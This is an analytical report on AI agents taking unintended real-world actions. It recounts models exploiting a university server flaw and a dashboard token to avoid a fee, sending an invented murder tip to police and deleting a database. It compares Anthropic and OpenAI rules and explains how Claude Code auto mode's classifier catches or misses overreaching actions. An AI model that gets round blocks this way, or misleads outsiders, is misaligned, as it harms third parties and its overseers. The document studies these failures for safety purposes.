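Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mostly describes persistence. After getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. Claude Mythos 5 learned that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor an access token, and used one to query a database without paying the fee. The murder tip is harder to describe as persistence, because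 Haiku 4.5 hadn't run into any obstacle and, having invented the task itself, could have invented another.

Some of the government forms may have been visa applications. PJ Media reports that a State Department official confirmed 20 applications from an Anthropic model, 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026, with the single application before the other 19, and says they were incomplete. The department processed none of them. Anthropic didn't name the agencies in its report, so these may not be the same cases.

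Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. It also said it didn't want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more capable, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the US government responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. The new White House unit behind the requirement hasn't said what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Companies can't report incidents they haven't found, which is one reason to want agents that report their own.

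### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026, three months after it released Haiku 4.5. We can therefore use the incident to check whether the constitution covers a case like this one, but not to judge whether the model disobeyed a text it had learned.

Anthropic accepts that waiting for a human slows down long tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. It asks Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

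When something blocks a task, such as a failed test or a denied permission, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning towards any conclusion that would let it finish some version of the task. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real. It may report that it can't see a way to do the task. Anthropic later found this kind of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 and called it biased reasoning. The guidance also applies to the research model, which could have reported that the practice form wouldn't load.

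Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns before it begins a task rather than abandon the task partway, since a half-finished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. This is sensible for something like moving a database, but an agent that discovers halfway through that its work is harming somebody shouldn't continue merely because it missed the best time to object.

Claude should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and what mistakes it made. Anthropic asks it to take ownership of mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-punishment, and to report any seriously unsanctioned behaviour of its own to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked. In the PocketOS confession, the agent took ownership of its mistakes, but its self-criticism was disproportionate.

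The honesty rules cover everyone Claude deals with, including people outside the task. They apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or a role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Haiku 4.5's "example content" doesn't fall under this exception, because the police had set up no role-play and couldn't have known the tip was an example. If the exception depended only on what the model had in mind, a model could send anyone a false statement and still count as honest by treating the exercise as practice.

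### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document with dated versions. Under the December 2025 version, a model doing long-running work should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. That scope includes which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval.

OpenAI also asks models to control side effects and communicate about them, with particular care over effects that are hard to reverse. This guidance fits the Philadelphia case better than a rule about destructive actions, because a model may well conclude that submitting a form isn't destructive, even though doing so affects a police department outside the task.

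OpenAI tells models not to mislead the user, either with false statements or by leaving out something that would materially change the user's understanding. This includes misleading the user about whether and how the model carried out an action. A model that recognises it has made a mistake should say so without being asked and offer a remedy, but apply it only if the user agrees.

Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, models should help users without flattering them or always agreeing, and should keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question. If a researcher had written "great run, any problems?", the model should have given the same account of the tip that it would have given an angry researcher.

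### The rules applied to the tip

The table assumes that Haiku 4.5 had followed each rule, and that its principal was the Anthropic team running the test.

| Rule | Before submitting the tip | After submitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before destructive actions (Anthropic) | Ask for confirmation, but only if the model sees a false tip as potentially destructive | Nothing further |
| Avoid motivated reasoning when blocked (Anthropic) | Nothing, because no obstacle had come up | Nothing further |
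| Raise concerns early (Anthropic) | Ask at the start whether example tasks may include sending forms to real organisations | Nothing, because the task is complete |
| Be honest with everyone, and about mistakes (Anthropic) | Don't send an invented sighting to people who will take it as real | Tell the team that it sent one |
| Stay within the agreed scope (OpenAI) | Check whether the task includes contacting outsiders | Stop submitting forms until the team has settled the scope |
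| Control and communicate side effects (OpenAI) | Choose a task that affects nobody else, or warn the team first | Tell the team that a police department has received the text |
| Be honest about actions and mistakes (OpenAI) | Little, because the rule mainly concerns misleading the user | Admit the mistake once it recognises one, and offer to draft a retraction |
| Don't be sycophantic (OpenAI) | Nothing | Give the same account whatever the team seems to want to hear |

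Several of these rules would have prevented the tip. Anthropic's honesty rule would have done so most directly, because the model only has to notice that it is about to tell somebody something false, without having to predict any harm.

Most of the other rules work only if the model first recognises its situation, for instance that a web form is a way of contacting people, or that text it invented is a mistake. If Haiku 4.5 regarded the whole exchange as an example, it could have read all these rules and concluded that few of them applied.

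### Where the two texts part, and what they leave open

In their texts, both companies want an agent to take more care before actions that are hard to reverse, to tell its principal honestly what it did, and to admit mistakes without being asked. Neither wants the agent to ask for permission constantly.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules differ over people outside the task. Anthropic's honesty rules apply directly to what an agent tells the police, while OpenAI's focus on the user, so under OpenAI's rules a false tip would more naturally fall under those on scope and side effects, or under the separate ban on illegal actions. That ban may not settle the matter, because giving police false information is typically an offence only when done knowingly.

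The companies also differ on what an agent should do after a mistake. OpenAI explicitly tells the model to wait for approval before attempting a remedy, while Anthropic asks Claude to stop and address serious misbehaviour and leaves more to its judgement. OpenAI's approach looks safer in the Philadelphia case, because a second message through the tip form, saying that the first was invented, would have been another unapproved submission to the police. The spam filter might have caught that one too.

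Neither company says how sure an agent must be before it reports a doubt about finished work. OpenAI's rule on mistakes applies to those the model "recognises", which could mean only those it is nearly certain about. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. OpenAI wrote that guidance mainly for answers to questions, but it would also be a sensible rule for actions. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about its confidence and to speak up when a course of action seems mistaken, which could cover a fairly weak doubt.

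The choice of reading can greatly change how much an agent reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent submits 1,000 forms overnight. Looking back, it is at least 95% sure that 2 were mistakes, and it sees a 20% to 95% chance that each of another 30 was. It reports 2 forms if only near certainty counts, but may report as many as 32 if any doubt that could change what the team does counts. A false murder tip could easily be among the 30. The team would want to hear about a 20% chance that the agent had misled the police, though probably not about a 20% chance that it had signed up for the wrong newsletter.

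An agent can avoid part of this problem by reporting what it did instead of whether it has doubts. Haiku 4.5 could have listed every form it had submitted at the end of its run, with the web address and the text. An engineer who read "police tip form, invented sighting" would have spotted the problem even if the model hadn't. Such lists get long, and sorting them isn't easy. A filter for official .gov addresses, for example, would have missed this form because the police collect tips at PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

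Other developers have published less about how an agent should handle its own mistakes. Google has public guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly about harmful content, and xAI has published the standing instructions it gives its Grok models. Both are useful to outsiders, but neither is a comparable account of how a model should weigh autonomy, side effects and honesty.

### Whether models follow written rules

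A company can publish an excellent rule and still release a model that breaks it, because written rules influence a model only through training or through instructions in its context, and both are imperfect.

Anthropic has some evidence that training on the constitution's principles helps. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude on model-written stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution. The stories didn't depict the situations in the tests. According to IFLScience, the share of runs in which the model sabotaged fictional cancer research fell from over 65% to around 45%, which is a real improvement but still a high rate.

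Explaining the rules seems to work better than just demonstrating them. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that training on examples of appropriate behaviour had a limited effect, and that Anthropic got stronger improvements when the examples also explained why a response was right. This favours documents that give reasons. A model given the reasons not to enter personal data or make purchases on strangers' websites is more likely to infer that it shouldn't send them false witness statements either.

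With these methods combined, Haiku 4.5, the same model that sent the tip, achieved a perfect score on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests for behaviour such as blackmail. A model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still fill in a form thoughtlessly, so a perfect score in one area is little evidence of how it will behave in another.

The score itself is also open to doubt. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the Haiku 4.5 system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. In that passage, Anthropic declined to give full results for an expanded version of the evaluation. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

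Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with similar situations in real use, at moments when an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models handled these moments less well in the tests, the opposite of what you might expect from such awareness. Simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

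This may explain the tip, though nobody has tested that explanation. If Haiku 4.5 thought the exercise was meant to produce varied and realistic examples, it would have considered a convincing tip good work. The finding also gives some reason to expect better conduct in ordinary use. But the test ran on live websites, so the police received the tip regardless of what the model believed about the test's purpose.

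OpenAI now tests directly whether its models follow its rules. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether models violate Model Spec principles, conceal obstacles that kept them from completing a task, or exceed their permissions. Models that did better in OpenAI's study of warnings also tended to respect warnings more in real use, so such tests can help compare models even when the absolute rates are inaccurate.

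Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this kind of misbehaviour less likely. It has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such actions. That works for a test, but an agent whose job is to submit forms needs access, so it needs some way to show a person the doubtful ones before submitting them.

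## Asking before acting in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two ways of checking an action before it happens. In the older one, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most commands and file changes in advance and waits for approval. In the newer one, auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions and the user sees few of them. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

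In Manual mode, users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But when Claude presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan arrives once and is written in ordinary language, while a permission prompt shows a single command and may be the fiftieth of the day. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

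### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the fixed order in which auto mode checks each action. Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it, or always require a prompt. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block the action. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing a live product, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outsiders.

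When the classifier blocks an action, the session normally continues, and Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

The classifier reads only the user's messages, the agent's requests to use tools, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, including its explanations, because the agent might write a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When the engineers left both in, the classifier caught fewer of the actions that went too far, much like the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning. When they removed the user's messages as well, it caught the most but also blocked things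 the user had plainly asked for.

This design catches an agent that exceeds its task, but not one that does the right task with the wrong facts. In the price case, the manager had asked for an email to 400 customers. The classifier would see that request and the email, but neither price list, because both lists reached the agent as tool results, so it would probably let the email go. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the agent may be less likely to ask about the price. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

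### Missed and needless blocks

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second stage, needless blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

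The trade-off makes sense given the limit of 20 blocks. If 8.5% of harmless actions were blocked, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 235 actions, and the user would have to approve actions manually again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it reflects about 9 misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

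In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

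Auto mode has a 17% miss rate, but people missed far more dangerous commands than it did in a study Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

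Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own codebases. Somebody guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous, since auto mode would have stopped few of the internal research model's actions in the hacking incidents.

The study's most useful result is that testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Still, you would expect this difference if repeated approval makes people less attentive.

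### How often Claude stops and how often users stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more on harder tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

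Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get credentials or access (12%), and ask for approval before acting (11%). These common reasons all concern what to do next, and none is a doubt about something Claude had already done. However, the list isn't exhaustive, and Claude classified the reasons.

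More experienced users interrupted Claude more often, but they also let it run with full automatic approval more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

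Interrupting an agent works well when it is writing code, which a user can test and revert, but less well when it is sending an email, which may have gone before anybody reacts. Agents that other companies build on Claude seem to get less supervision on difficult work. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, though it tends to overstate human involvement.

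### Whether agents ask when a task is vague

Usage data can't show whether Claude should have asked more or less, because nobody knows what each user really wanted. An experimenter can solve this problem by hiding part of a complete task, since the full version specifies what is wanted.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real software problems, with descriptions that GPT-4o had shortened by removing details such as error messages. Models tried each problem with the full description, with the short one alone, and with the short one plus an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full text. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing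 and was probably more patient than a real one, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

Most models were poor at deciding when to ask. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked needlessly on 8% of complete descriptions and failed to ask on 44% of the shortened ones. When the prompt said that asking was critical to success, those rates fell to 3% and 18%. Other models didn't improve on both measures. With moderate encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its missed questions from 81% to 9%, but its needless ones rose from zero to 24%. Llama 3.1 asked questions about 95% of the complete descriptions, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

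The researchers shortened those descriptions before the work began, so an agent could in principle notice the problem immediately. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the gaps mostly become apparent during the work. Each of the 300 tasks, half in software and half in writing database queries, has three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. An agent can ask a simulated human, which answers only if the question concerns one of these details. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, with database tasks first and software tasks second.

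| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 44.7% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 45.7% / 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 64.4% / 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 45.7% / 73.7% |

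When the models couldn't ask questions, they solved almost none of these tasks, because the researchers had kept only tasks that nobody could pass by guessing. The scores in the middle column are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that spots each gap 61% of the time would find all four in a task only about 14% of the time.

If each useful question resolved one gap, Opus 4.6 asked roughly 2 needless questions per database task and nearly 4 per software task. The simulated human rejected any question that didn't match a planted gap, so a real person might have found some of these questions reasonable.

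Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description, so a round of questions at the start would have missed most of them. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its answer anyway. Recognising a doubt and raising it are separate skills that can be trained, at least in part. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

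*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 341 projects that began with a vague request. Clarifying the request first improved the written requirements and the later code, but the models that asked the most effective questions didn't always write the best requirements.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss that catching the error would avert, d the chance that the person would catch it if asked, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person still misses the error with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is cheaper when

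p × d × L > c.

Suppose an interruption costs $5 of somebody's time. If an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error could cost $5,000, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors, the expected benefit of asking is $50, so the agent should ask. If the chance of error is 0.1% and the possible loss is $20, the expected benefit is one cent, which is less than the cost of the interruption.

L grows as more people see the result and as it becomes harder to undo. The table applies the rule to three things the agent might do with a price that is $60 too low, again with p at 2% and d at 50%.

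| Action | Loss if the price is wrong | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Save it in a draft that only the manager reads | $5 to correct | 5 cents |
| Put it on the website for an hour, during which 3 customers order | $180 | $1.80 |
| Email it to 400 customers | $24,000 | $240 |

Only the email justifies a $5 question. The website figure is correct only if somebody notices the error within the hour. If nobody noticed for a month and 90 customers ordered, the loss would be $5,400 and the benefit of asking would be $54. An error that is hard to spot can therefore be almost as serious as one that is hard to reverse.

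The agent had no particular reason to doubt the $480 price before it sent the email, so p, the chance that the price was wrong, was low. But with $24,000 at stake, asking is worthwhile even if that chance is only 1 in 2,400. The agent can therefore ask before sending the email without also asking about every draft.

Reviewers who approve out of habit catch fewer errors, which lowers d. In the $5,000 example, if the reviewer catches 5% of errors instead of 50%, the benefit falls from $50 to $5, which only just covers the cost of asking. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

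Adding prompts can let more serious errors through. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, 5 of them like the $5,000 case and 95 like the $20 one. If it asks only about the 5, and the user catches errors at the testers' early rate of 17%, the questions prevent an expected loss of $85 and cost $25. If it asks about all 100, and the risky ones come late in the day, when the user catches only 5% of errors, the questions prevent an expected loss of about $25 and cost $500.

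### When the agent misjudges its own action

The rule needs an estimate of p, and self-attribution bias can make the agent estimate it poorly. An agent with that bias would apply the formula correctly but conclude, from a bad estimate, that it needn't ask.

Underestimating the chance of error, p, matters less when the potential loss is larger. In the $5,000 example, asking is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2%. If the true chance is 2%, the agent can underestimate it almost tenfold and still make the right decision. For the email to 400 customers, the agent can underestimate it by a factor of nearly 48. With a loss of $600, the threshold is about 1.7%, so even a small underestimate would stop the agent from asking.

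The agent can also misjudge L. One reason Anthropic gives for dangerous agent actions is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. By its own account, the PocketOS agent made this kind of mistake before it deleted the database. A high true L gives no margin for error if the agent believes it is working on something disposable.

### Fixed triggers and the agent's judgement

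A fixed trigger avoids both estimates by requiring a person's approval for a whole class of actions, such as deletion or publication, however sure the agent is. For example, a Claude Code user can write a rule that always forces a prompt for a given kind of command, even in auto mode. Claude Code also has a safeguard for commands it recognises as deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory. In an auto mode terminal session, the user normally has two minutes to respond, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody does.

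Treating silence as a refusal is sensible when an agent asks to delete files, because they can still be deleted later. It would be a poor default for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping can itself cause damage.

Triggers also last longer than instructions given in conversation. If a user tells Claude not to publish its changes yet, the classifier treats that as a reason to block publishing, but it has to find the message in the record each time. Anthropic warns that a summary of a long session may omit the message, and recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

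It is hard to choose triggers that are rare enough for people to keep reading the prompts. If Claude Code asked before every deletion, it would ask about every temporary file, and users would soon approve deletions without looking. Asking before irreversible actions looks more manageable. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appear irreversible, which would mean about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. But somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible, and if the agent decides, its bias again affects when it asks. A list written in advance avoids that problem but leaves gaps, like the one that let a false tip reach the Philadelphia police.

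The price agent could not have learned from any list that two files in a shared folder disagreed. Noticing that takes judgement, which also affects d, because a person can catch only what the question makes visible. A trigger on mass emails would stop the agent and show the manager "Send this email to 400 customers?", and the manager would probably say yes, having asked for the email. An agent that had thought about its evidence could use the same interruption to say that the $480 figure comes from a file nobody has marked as approved, and ask whether finance has confirmed it.
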